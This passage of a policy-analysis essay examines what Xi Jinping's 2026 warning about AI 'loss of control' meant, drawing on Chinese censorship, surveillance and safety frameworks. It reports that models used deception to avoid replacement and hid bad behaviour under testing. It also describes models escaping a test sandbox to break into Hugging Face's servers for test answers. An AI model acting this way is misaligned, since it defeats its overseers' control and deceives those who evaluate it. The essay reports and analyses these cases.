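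The evidence that people are using the technology is better. By spring 2026, China was processing 140 trillion tokens a day, according to Fortune (2026). Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write. Liu Liehong, who runs the National Data Administration, described them as a "settlement unit" linking the supply of technology with commercial demand. He was talking about AI as a commodity to sell, like electricity.

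Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the New York Times, in the article that The Star reprinted, that the Party's legitimacy depends heavily on growth, so it does not want regulation to scare away investment.

### What waste does not explain

The main objection is that a warning about waste differs from a warning about AI running out of control. An idle data centre loses money, but it doesn't cause false information, data theft or loss of control, the dangers listed in Xinhua's feature.

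The reporters used *shikong* specifically about technology, and they discussed the balance between old and new industries separately. So although the word alone could cover a rush of bad investment, it doesn't support the growth reading here.

Supporters of the growth reading can reply that it describes the speech's main purpose and need not explain every sentence. Governments routinely promote an industry while regulating its hazards, and false information and data theft could make people less willing to use AI. The April 2025 Politburo session had the same mixture. In its headline, Xinhua called for AI to be "strongly oriented toward applications" and to develop in an "orderly" way, although Xi also asked for risk monitoring that day.

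The five-year plan supports part of this reply. Its promised crackdown on deepfakes and data abuse addresses much the same problems as the first two dangers in the Xinhua sentence, and it appears in a chapter on building a healthy environment for development. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told the DigiChina forum that Chinese regulators often let a new technology spread and step in once concrete problems appear. A leader who takes that approach could well urge rapid adoption and also ask officials to catch problems early.

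Loss of control is harder to explain if the speech was mainly about growth. Reporters may have added the phrase to the end of a list, since we can trace little of the sentence to Xi. But he raised related worries under his own name that July, when he asked at the World AI Conference in Shanghai how people should live with machines that begin to think, and how to ensure safety when algorithms take part in decisions. These remarks make it hard to argue that wasted investment was his only worry about AI. They don't settle what he told provincial officials in January, because in July he was speaking to a largely diplomatic audience about global governance.

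## The view that control means the Party's control of information and society

Some foreign observers give a political explanation for the January warning, which wasteful investment doesn't explain very well. In their view, AI is "out of control" when people use it in ways the Party cannot supervise. A chatbot could give millions of users ideas that censors keep out of newspapers. Machine-written text could help people organise against officials. If companies replace workers with AI too quickly, the workers may protest. Xinhua's sentence gives this view some support, since the first danger it mentions is false information.

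The most explicit official statement of the fear came eight months after the speech, in an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. His essay of 13 September 2026, printed in a magazine that belongs to the CAC, listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). Chen wrote that hostile use of AI could endanger political, institutional and ideological security (Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability*, 2026). He expected "hostile forces" to use deepfakes, generated text and social media bots to invent political rumours and stir up divisions, which he called "cognitive warfare" (InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site).

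The translator David Cowhig (2026) explained that the danger lay in how cheaply networks of accounts could produce persuasive, varied and apparently human writing on an industrial scale. Keyword filters catch people who repeat the same phrase, but would struggle with a million posts that each make the same point in different words.

Chen's ministry also warned in August 2025 that training data often contains false information, fabricated narratives and biased viewpoints, and called this a fundamental challenge to AI safety, according to Zou (2025), in *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*. The term "biased viewpoints" is flexible enough that an unwelcome account of Chinese history could count as pollution, just as a wrong medical fact could.

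Chen's essay is good evidence of what the security services fear, but weaker evidence of what Xi meant in his speech, because Chen's job is to protect the regime. Chen also warned about AI that finds flaws in computer systems and writes malware to exploit them, which has little to do with censorship.

### How the Party tamed the internet

People who hold this view point to the history of the Chinese internet. In the article that The Star reprinted, the New York Times wrote that the internet once looked like an existential threat to the Party. Beijing then subdued it by censoring it and tightly controlling the largest internet companies.

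Much of this depends on platform liability, which makes companies answerable for what their users post. Officials decide what is unacceptable, and the companies have to find and remove it. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the think tank ASPI, describes these companies as "deputised" to police their own users. The Party calls this "self-discipline". Users get little explanation of how companies make these decisions and have no formal way to appeal.

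Since every platform needs censors, censorship has become an industry. Ryan and colleagues cite research by the Open Technology Fund that found more than 3,000 recruitment companies supplying censorship staff in 2025. They also examined 100 job advertisements for content reviewers. Most of the jobs were open to new graduates, and the most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), below the average in big cities. Some employers asked for "political acumen".

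The government later extended its control from what people post to what software recommends. Since March 2022, companies have had to ensure that their recommendation algorithms "adhere to mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", a term that usually means praise for Party policies and national achievements. They also have to tell officials how the algorithms work, and officials pay closer attention to apps with more influence on public opinion.

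Even the most successful entrepreneurs are vulnerable. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) write in *AI-tocracy* that Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, was held for months after angering the Party. The authorities never announced a detention, but Ma did disappear from public view.

The comparison with AI is natural because many of the companies are the same. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance all develop AI models and have years of experience doing what censors want. Zhipu, a newer company, told investors that the rules on AI services make it a gatekeeper against information the government considers illegal.

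But AI may be harder to control. A platform can hold back a post while a reviewer checks it, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer for each user within seconds. And once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download it and run it without going through a company. Someone who believes that Xi was worried about information could argue that he was worried because the old methods might not be enough.

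### The November 2025 session on online content

On 28 November 2025, less than eight weeks before the Party School speech, the Politburo held a study session on "online ecosystem governance", the Party's name for managing what people see and say on the internet. According to the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), Xi called this governance a matter of national development and national security. He wanted unified leadership from the Party centre, and told officials to "draw our swords" against "online chaos". He also wanted platforms and bloggers to become "spreaders of positive energy".

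He discussed AI only briefly, saying that the profusion of new technologies such as AI and big data brings "new challenges" for this work but also "supporting conditions". He then asked officials to encourage new internet technologies, find uses for them, and improve security regulation.

CSET's translators concluded that the Party still worries about its control over online discussion, but that Xi seems to see AI more as an aid to that control than a threat to it. They relied on very few words, and Xi did mention the challenges first. But the session was about censorship, so he could easily have warned about chatbots, and the summary contains no such warning.

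This fits poorly with the political reading. If Xi thought in November that AI would help the Party manage the internet, he probably wasn't warning in January that AI was about to end the Party's hold over it. He may have been worried more narrowly about AI in the hands of people the Party doesn't control. Chen seems to have that worry while also being enthusiastic about the technology. According to StratNews Global, he called for AI and real-time surveillance platforms to modernise his ministry in an article for Study Times, the Central Party School's newspaper.

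### AI as a tool of censorship

The ASPI study is the most detailed recent account of how Chinese companies and officials use AI for control. Ryan and colleagues tested models and read procurement documents, company materials and job advertisements, mostly from 2023 to 2025. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, funded the work.

They found that AI now does much of the work of online censorship. Software scans text, images and video, deletes obvious violations within seconds, and passes doubtful cases to human reviewers. People are still better at spotting satire, coded language and newly sensitive subjects. The reviewers are among the lowest-paid workers in the industry, and companies use their decisions to train software that may replace them.

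The largest technology companies sell these tools to others. Baidu offers its system online or as software that clients install on their own servers. Tencent's version assigns risk scores to users based on their behaviour, and can check nicknames, group messages and announcements on workplace platforms. A smaller company, Eefung, sells governments and businesses early warnings about public opinion on social networks. Much of this information comes from the sellers, so it is better evidence of what customers want than of how well the products work.

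The state has also paid for tools that the market would not provide. Commercial models handle Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages poorly because companies have little reason to spend money on them. According to Ryan and colleagues, the government is supporting models that can analyse public opinion in these languages, with the stated purpose of monitoring and controlling communication. This is probably the study's clearest example of AI developed mainly for political control.

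The researchers also tested whether chatbots censor what they say about pictures. They collected 160 images on 12 sensitive topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, and added ordinary images for comparison. They asked four Chinese models, along with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe each picture and explain its likely meaning. They asked in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran each test three times.

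The Chinese models refused more often than the American ones and left out more sensitive details. Refusals were especially common through computing services based in Singapore but also occurred through American ones, which suggests that developers had built some of the censorship into the models. Alibaba's Qwen showed the strongest signs of this. DeepSeek's model was harder to judge because it was smaller and may not have recognised what the pictures showed. The difference between Chinese and American models was one of degree, at least on this test, since ChatGPT also moderated its answers on sensitive pictures. Gemini seemed to have the fewest restrictions.

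### Surveillance and unrest

Chinese police were using AI to recognise faces long before chatbots became popular. In 2022, people protested against strict Covid-19 lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper. Police tracked down protesters, including some who had covered their faces, and visited them at home to warn them not to protest again.

Local governments now want software that can combine and interpret all the data they collect. Shanghai's Pudong district has a "City Brain" that tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to waste disposal, and had access to at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. In 2023, one town in the district ordered a connected system, ultimately from Baidu. The town wanted it to spot illegally parked cars and also to monitor crowds in real time and raise alarms, so the same equipment can serve both city services and the police.

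Prosecutors in Shanghai also use an AI system that recommends sentences. If they want to drop a case that the software recommends prosecuting, they have to explain why and get approval. But Ryan and colleagues concede that AI in the justice system makes existing threats worse and may not create new ones. Chinese courts already answered to the Party before the software was introduced. In 2024 they acquitted 418 people, a conviction rate of 99.7%.

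The economists Beraja and colleagues tested whether surveillance AI helps the state prevent unrest. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. They compared these with police purchases of facial-recognition technology, which they found by searching almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

The researchers first tested whether unrest leads police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police might already have been planning to buy more in those places, so they also looked only at unrest that could be predicted from local weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. This gave a larger estimate of 0.35 to 0.38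 standard deviations.

It is harder to tell whether the technology works, because police buy the most where they expect the most trouble. The researchers got around this by checking whether weather that usually makes unrest more likely had less effect in places that already owned more facial recognition. In simplified form, they estimated:

unrest = a × (AI owned by police) + b × (weather that favours unrest) + c × (that weather × AI owned by police) + other factors

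If AI helps suppress unrest, *c* should be negative. In the main estimate, *b* was about 0.92 and *c* about −0.23. The effect of the weather was therefore about a quarter smaller in a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI. The effect fell by half or more where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

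This is fairly good evidence that police AI reduces unrest, though the size of the effect is uncertain. In two of the four versions of the calculation, *c* was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. The data also ends before modern chatbots arrived, and they raise different problems from cameras. Beraja and colleagues caution against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

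They also found that police contracts helped the companies that won them. Two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, some of them for commercial customers. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting. If that pattern still holds, spending on AI for political control could also help growth, so Xi didn't have to choose between the two.

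### Jobs and social stability

Unemployment could cause unrest even if censorship were perfect. On 21 January 2026, the day after Xi's speech, vice-minister of industry Zhang Yunming sounded confident when the subject came up at a press conference, according to Trivium China's *China is torn on the AI unemployment question* (2026). Six days later, the labour ministry announced that it was drafting a document on AI's effects on jobs, according to Li's *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift* (2026). The ministry must have started work before the speech or very soon after it. Urban unemployment had averaged 5.2% in 2025, so the ministry wasn't reacting to a collapse in employment.

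In March, labour minister Wang Xiaoping acknowledged that AI was "profoundly impacting employment", according to CGTN's *China to leverage AI to create new jobs, says minister* (2026). But she said China could keep employment stable over the next five years, according to Reuters' *China says it can keep jobs stable over next 5 years* (2026). In Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs*, Shujing He, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, said the government gave higher priority to spreading AI than to preventing job losses, and that this left officials room to respond later.

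The State Council's General Office responded in October with guidelines that set out 18 tasks. The office told officials to introduce AI first in dangerous jobs and industries short of workers, and to manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of its use in labour-intensive industries, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). It encouraged companies to warn workers before introducing AI on a large scale, but didn't require them to. It also asked for a way to assess, monitor and give early warning of risks to employment, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Xi had used similar language in April 2025 about AI risks in general.

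The guidelines show that by October the government was willing to slow the use of AI in some industries to protect jobs. Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences urged officials to prepare before the effects arrived, though he considered them highly uncertain.

Still, this is weak evidence of what Xi meant in January. Job losses are not among the dangers in Xinhua's sentence, and none of these officials described them as AI getting out of control or mentioned protests. Many of the measures also fit the growth reading. Nie Riming of the Shanghai Institute of Finance and Law told the South China Morning Post that employment is "ultimately a growth issue" when commenting on a broader employment plan that the government released in 2026.

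### The Party's own account

Chinese leaders say that public order benefits ordinary people. At the November session, Xi said that online chaos harms "the interests of the masses". Chen presented his proposals similarly, calling for a risk control system to keep AI's development healthy and orderly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

Some of the controls clearly protect people and are hard to explain as a way of silencing critics. Baidu says it has helped police with more than 100 criminal cases, using moderation tools that focus on fraud and cybercrime. In December 2025, the government published draft rules to stop people becoming dependent on companion chatbots, and to make companies step in when users show signs of wanting to harm themselves. Regulators also slowed approvals of self-driving technology after a crash in March 2025 killed three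 students in a Xiaomi car using its assisted-driving mode.

Ryan and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that AI safety in China serves the state rather than the individual, because it can serve both. But the Party's account wrongly treats the two aims as one. At the same session where Xi spoke of the people's interests, he called for more online propaganda about the Party's theories and described the internet as an important front for "ideological leadership". The same software and reviewers can remove a scam or a complaint about an official, and a user who cannot appeal has little chance of finding out which rule applied.

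### What this implies about January

The Chinese state's use of AI for censorship and surveillance is well documented, but it doesn't establish what worried Xi in January. A government can use AI to watch its citizens and also fear accidents, foreign hackers or AI systems that their operators can't control.

The wording of the Xinhua sentence also fits poorly with the political reading. The word "even" before the last danger suggests that the reporters meant something further and worse than false information. If *shikong* meant only that the Party was losing control of what people read, the end of the sentence would largely repeat the beginning.

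In November, Xi's term for disorder on the internet was *luanxiang*, which the translators rendered as "chaos". The use of a different word, *shikong*, in January is some evidence that he was talking about something else, though only weak evidence if the reporters chose that word themselves.

The audience makes the political reading more plausible. Provincial leaders are responsible for public order, so a warning about AI-generated rumours would have been useful to them. This probably best explains why false information comes first in the sentence. Data theft also fits reasonably well, since Chen later warned that foreign intelligence services could use AI to collect state secrets. But the last danger fits this reading only if the reporters used an unusually strong phrase for a problem they had already named.

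## The view that the warning is about AI escaping human control

Eleven days before Xi's speech, the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, printed an interview about machines that people might be unable to understand or stop. Xinhua's reporters later wrote of technology getting "out of control" (*shikong*). Those who think the warning was about AI systems themselves read *shikong* as AI researchers usually do, and their reading also fits the word "even" in Xinhua's sentence.

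### Zeng Yi in the People's Daily

Zeng Yi, the scientist in the interview, works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and runs a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), roughly "Why the world is watching superintelligence", he told the newspaper's commentator Peng Fei that artificial general intelligence would be a tool with roughly human abilities and many uses, while superintelligence would exceed people in every respect. He expects superintelligence to be close to a living thing, with its own awareness and with thoughts that people would struggle to follow, let alone control.

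He had some evidence from existing systems. Researchers had found that leading language models sometimes used deception to preserve themselves when they faced replacement, and hid bad behaviour when they recognised a test. He argued that if today's models do this, we should expect worse from superintelligence.

Peng objected that people have always learned to manage new technologies eventually. Zeng replied that superintelligence can't be compared to any earlier tool, because it may think for itself and surpass the people managing it. He called failed alignment and loss of control the central risks. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. A small mismatch might do little harm in a weak system but could be catastrophic in a far more capable one. Developers also train models on text from the internet, which is full of examples of people behaving badly.

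Zeng's most technical claim was that reinforcement learning from human feedback would very probably fail for superintelligence. In this method, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters like. He didn't explain why it would fail, but the rest of the interview suggests two reasons. People can't reliably rate work they don't understand, and a model that behaves well only during tests will get good ratings.

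Zeng's solution is less convincing. He wants superintelligence to develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism, since rules imposed from outside may not hold. He did not explain how developers could produce these qualities or check that they were real. But his criticism of human feedback doesn't depend on this solution, or on whether machines can become conscious.

Zeng also separated short-term problems from long-term ones in a way that resembles the January warning. He listed privacy leaks and false information as typical short-term problems, which developers can handle through repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation. He said the real long-term challenge was alignment. Xinhua's reporters likewise put false information and data theft first and loss of control last, though there is no evidence that they had read the interview.

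On the other hand, Xi compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, just after Zeng had told the country's officials and Party members that such comparisons don't work for superintelligence. Xi was talking about AI in general, so he didn't contradict Zeng, but he doesn't seem to have been repeating Zeng's argument either.

Zeng ended by saying it would be better to slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush. The People's Daily published his argument nine months before the science writer Fang Shimin claimed, in *中国人工智能大跃进的智障逻辑* (2026), a scathing article on China's AI boom, that a debate about whether AI is dangerous could not take place in China and that nobody would allow it. Fang is therefore wrong that such a debate is impossible, though he may be right about the general mood, which he described as overexcited from top to bottom.

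### Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and other scientists

Zeng is one of several senior Chinese scientists who have made this argument. The best known is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao divided AI risks into three kinds: larger versions of existing cybersecurity problems, disruption to society, and threats to human survival.

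Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who now leads an AI institute at Tsinghua, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. The paper, published in the journal Science in May 2024, warned that companies were building systems that could act and pursue goals on their own. Such a system might win people's trust, acquire money and computing power, and copy itself to servers around the world. People might then be unable to regain control. The paper asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

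In March 2024, Yao, Zhang, Zeng and other Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or act to increase its own power unduly. Zhang has also proposed that every robot and AI agent should belong to an identifiable person or company, so that someone is answerable for what it does. That would help trace an accident, but would do less to stop a system that was evading its owner.

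These statements matter here only if officials pay attention to scientists. The blog post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, on the views of the researchers Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, argues that they do, and that not all Chinese policy originates in Xi's pronouncements. Scientists' language has plausibly reached Xi at least once. In the forum that Webster and Loke published on the April 2025 Politburo session, Scott Singer traced Xi's description of AI as a "global public good" to international statements such as one that scientists issued in Venice in 2024. The Venice meeting was part of the same series as the earlier one in Beijing.

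A borrowed phrase is modest evidence for this view, especially since "public good" also suits China's diplomacy. Singer said that the safety movement was gaining influence but remained a minority position in Chinese technology policy. Its members have built some institutions but have not persuaded most of their colleagues that superintelligence is an urgent problem. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes one of those institutions.

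### Two frameworks on loss of control

TC260, the standards committee, brought these concerns into official technical guidance. Transformer's *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire* describes how the committee brought together groups of technical experts to examine AI's risks and suggest remedies. Version 1.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in September 2024, covered loss of control in one item at the end of its list of ethical risks, but that item was quite specific. It described how an AI system might acquire outside resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people.

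In version 2.0, published in September 2025, TC260 added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and warned that an uncontrolled AI could threaten humanity's survival and development. It recommended that people keep the final decision and be able to intervene in a system or shut it down. It also proposed grading risks by how intelligent a system is and by where and how widely people use it. A company can use these grades to judge roughly how much care to take, but they don't specify the ability at which a developer should stop.

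Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework includes stopping points and treats loss of control as a separate category from misuse, accidents and wider social harm. Under the framework, developers first ask where they will deploy a model, what could cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make that harm possible. They then compare test results with two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a "red line" marks a risk that nobody should accept.

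A model below the yellow line can go into ordinary use while its developers keep monitoring it. If a model is between the yellow and red lines, its developers should add safeguards and restrict who can use it. If a model crosses a red line, they should suspend its deployment, development or both.

The laboratory and its partners also applied the method to leading models from several countries. Four of the seven areas they tested bear directly on loss of control: whether a model could do AI research without supervision, deceive people strategically, copy itself, or collude with other models. No model crossed a red line. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and strategic deception, but some reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) were in the yellow zone for both. The results date from July 2025, and developers have released far more capable models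 since then, so they are weak evidence of how close today's systems are to a red line.

Neither framework is legally binding, and China's binding rules on AI services are separate. But the frameworks are good evidence of what Chinese specialists meant by "loss of control" before January 2026. TC260 and the laboratory wrote them in Chinese, largely for engineers, and used the term for machines that people can't stop. They dealt with false information elsewhere.

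### Xi's Shanghai speech of July 2026

Xi returned to the subject on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he began his account of technological change with the same three inventions as in January. The steam engine "heralded the industrial civilization", electricity lit up modern society, and the internet connected the world. He then listed questions that people now have to answer, starting with how to get along with "thinking machines".

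In the second of his four recommendations, on safety, Xi asked governments to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. TC260 had used the Chinese terms, *neisheng* and *yansheng*, in version 2.0 of its framework to separate flaws in the technology from the wider consequences of using it. Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as he had in April 2025. He said these systems should "prevent abuses and malicious use, and ensure that AI is always under human control".

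The order of that sentence supports the loss-of-control reading. Xi named abuse and malicious use, which are things people do with AI, and then added human control as a further aim. He wouldn't have needed the second half if he had been thinking only of criminals and propagandists. But China's diplomatic texts had included "always under human control" since 2023, so its use in Shanghai doesn't show that he had become more worried.

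Three days later, the state-run China News Service published a more telling line in *谈人工智能，习近平用了一句中国古语* (2026), a feature on an old saying that Xi had quoted at the conference. It wrote that, "as President Xi said", the faster AI develops, the more promptly governments must improve measures to guard against *shikong*. The sentence has no quotation marks around the warning, but unlike Xinhua's in January, it names Xi as the speaker. So by July, Chinese state media were openly crediting him with a warning about loss of control.

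According to the same feature, Xi also told China's leading scientists and engineers in 2014 that some AI robots already had a considerable ability to think and learn autonomously. At the time, he presented this as a reason to plan ahead and press on with the technology.

### The journal *Qiushi* on models that break out

A week after the keynote, *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary with *shikong* in its title, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), roughly "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?" Zhong Yan wrote it in response to an incident that month at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

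OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, could find and exploit security flaws. Researchers had relaxed some safety limits for the test but had not given the models direct internet access. According to Zhong, the models used a flaw to get out of their isolated environment, worked out that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong compared this to a student who climbs out of the exam hall and searches the teacher's office for the answers.

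Zhong then explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up the Earth to do it. The AI has no malice, but it removes whatever stands in the way of its task. Zhong's practical lesson was that an AI may end up acting unsafely even if every sentence people say to it is safe, because it can combine thousands of small steps into a route its designers never imagined. This lesson fits very poorly with a concern about censorship.

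The commentary was reasonably balanced about the likelihood of disaster. Zhong reported Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will get completely out of control, and the view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that people who fear a takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong thought opinion was moving towards Hinton, but said that refusing to develop AI was not the answer. Zhong also criticised American policy for leaving AI to the market and giving too little attention to safety.

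The printed journal went further on 16 November with *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the practical problems of governing AI internationally. An author signing as Qing Yuan wrote that people were already using deepfakes to manipulate public opinion across borders, and that criminals had used AI to attack water and electricity systems in several cities. Qing Yuan added that military systems were leaving commanders less time to decide, so an algorithm's mistake could escalate a conflict.

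Qing wrote that, "more alarming still", frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Qing had already warned that advanced agents were showing signs of continuous self-evolution, and that existing tests could not predict the limits of their abilities.

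*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The post also gives reasons for caution: readers may take the passage as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, Qing didn't ask anyone to slow down, and some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa*, usually translated as "intelligence explosion", to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

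The dispute over translation matters somewhat because researchers use "intelligence explosion" for a specific process in which AI systems build better AI systems, faster and faster. Qing's remarks about self-evolving agents make that meaning fairly likely. Even on the looser translation, the rest of the sentence describes machines with goals of their own and a threat to human survival.

On 27 November the journal's website republished the essay's opening section as a separate article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). The editors kept the sentence on human survival, so they evidently didn't regard it as a slip. They weren't singling it out, since they also kept the passages on deepfakes and on poor countries' lack of computing power.

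### The sceptics' reply

Many observers interpreted the July keynote as a foreign policy statement. AP's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026) presented it as a call for international cooperation and a rebuke to the United States for restricting technology. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, treated Xi's attendance as a sign that AI was becoming central to China's geopolitical strategy. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) connected that phrase to a long-standing Chinese narrative about the consequences of missing earlier technological revolutions.

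There is plenty in the speech to support their reading. Right after asking for human control, Xi told governments not to stretch the idea of national security or put one country's security above another's, a familiar complaint about American export controls. Much of the rest was about training, equipment and institutions for developing countries.

Qing's essay has the same problem. Qing criticises export controls and small clubs of rich countries at length, and recommends starting practical cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. None of that would help with a model that escapes its developers. Qing does regret that distrust between the great powers is blocking joint risk assessments, and calls for safety "red lines", but doesn't say where those lines should be.

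Sheehan described a similar mixture in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024), writing that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition and the pursuit of better technology. That description still fits two years later. But a government can believe a danger is real and also use it for diplomatic purposes, as governments do with nuclear weapons.

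The other complaint is that Chinese leaders say AI must be controllable without saying what would count as losing control or who must prevent it. Webster and Loke's contributors had this difficulty with the April 2025 session. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou thought it plausible but unconfirmed that the Politburo had discussed the most advanced risks. Johanna Costigan thought policymakers tacitly favoured artificial general intelligence as long as it was useful and had basic safety mechanisms. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) similarly found that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

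Officials also differ in emphasis. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, points out that the September essay on AI risks by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, doesn't mention human extinction. Chen put social stability first and cyberthreats second. This is a serious problem for the claim that the leadership as a whole fears runaway machines, because Chen should have known if that fear had been the main message of Xi's January speech.

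A more cynical explanation is that Beijing talks about AI's dangers in order to slow down American companies, which have the strongest models. Zhong's commentary gives this some support, since Zhong asks the world's leading AI companies to be prudent and uses an American accident to criticise American policy.

But Beijing turned down a much better opportunity to hold American companies back. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models. Instead of praising him, China's Foreign Ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Beijing saw such calls as an attempt to hold China back.

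Amodei had also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) argues that the official replies were mostly about those demands and his description of China. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had said that safety might require slowing down, and Beijing had made no official statement about it. The replies to Amodei could also suggest that Beijing doesn't take loss of control seriously, but the paper's explanation is more convincing.

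Sheehan and Zhuang found that Chinese specialists were mostly sceptical of a slowdown, doubting Amodei's motives or whether the plan could work. But some influential people in AI policy told them privately that they were increasingly concerned about the most advanced systems and interested in slowing down as one response. Thorbecke reported that Eric Xu, a chairman of the technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the kind of risk that Americans were debating. That doubt may also make the issue feel less urgent in China.

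Several of the passages above are hard to explain as diplomacy, however one reads the speeches. Zeng told a domestic newspaper that human feedback would probably fail. Zhong's point about safe sentences and unsafe actions is no use as a bargaining position. Qing listed deepfakes, crime and war separately before describing AI with its own goals, so "escaping human constraints" can't be a polite name for any of them.

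### What later texts can tell us about January

Most of the strongest evidence comes from after the speech. Between January and November 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which models broke out of tests. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) described their effect on official thinking in September, and quoted the investor Kevin Xu as seeing "more similarities than differences" between Chinese and American concerns about AI safety. A Party journal could therefore have become alarmed in the summer about a risk that had barely worried the leadership when Xi spoke in January.

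The evidence from before 20 January is thinner but still useful. In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee called for a system of oversight to ensure AI safety. TC260 had warned about a threat to human survival, a state-backed laboratory had set red lines, and the People's Daily had just printed Zeng's interview. Chinese specialists had already given "technology out of control" a meaning that Xinhua's reporters could use.

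Their sentence still poses a difficulty for this reading, because they described loss of control as a possible result of *misapplying* AI and other frontier technologies. Zeng's superintelligence could escape without anyone misapplying it, if its developers had failed to give it the right goals. The sentence also covers quantum technology and biotechnology, which have no goals. For an engineered virus, "out of control" would mean that it had spread beyond the laboratory.

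So the reporters may have meant something broader than a machine that resists its makers, perhaps any powerful technology that people use carelessly and then can't contain, such as AI that breaks out of a test. That meaning would also have made more sense to the Party School audience. A provincial governor can't do much about the goals of a frontier model, but can ask whether a local laboratory or power company knows how to shut its systems down.

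## Whether the rules test for forbidden content or for dangerous abilities

A Chinese company has to check whether a chatbot produces forbidden content before offering it to the public. No binding rule sets a test for whether the underlying model could help somebody build a weapon, copy itself to another server or resist a shutdown. A governor who wanted to know whether a local AI company could shut its model down would therefore probably not find the answer in the company's registration papers.

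A content test checks whether a model's answers contain anything on a list, so a polite refusal passes. A test for dangerous abilities tries to find the most a model can do. Testers may remove the model's safeguards first, because a criminal might do the same, so a refusal is no reassurance. A weak model that repeats ethnic slurs would fail a content test even though it is no use to a terrorist, while a highly capable model that could design a virus but declines to do so would pass.

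Companies have to act on regulations, so regulations are in some ways better evidence of the state's priorities than a sentence in a news feature.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

China has no comprehensive AI law, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Companies instead follow regulations on particular kinds of service, and a product can fall under several.

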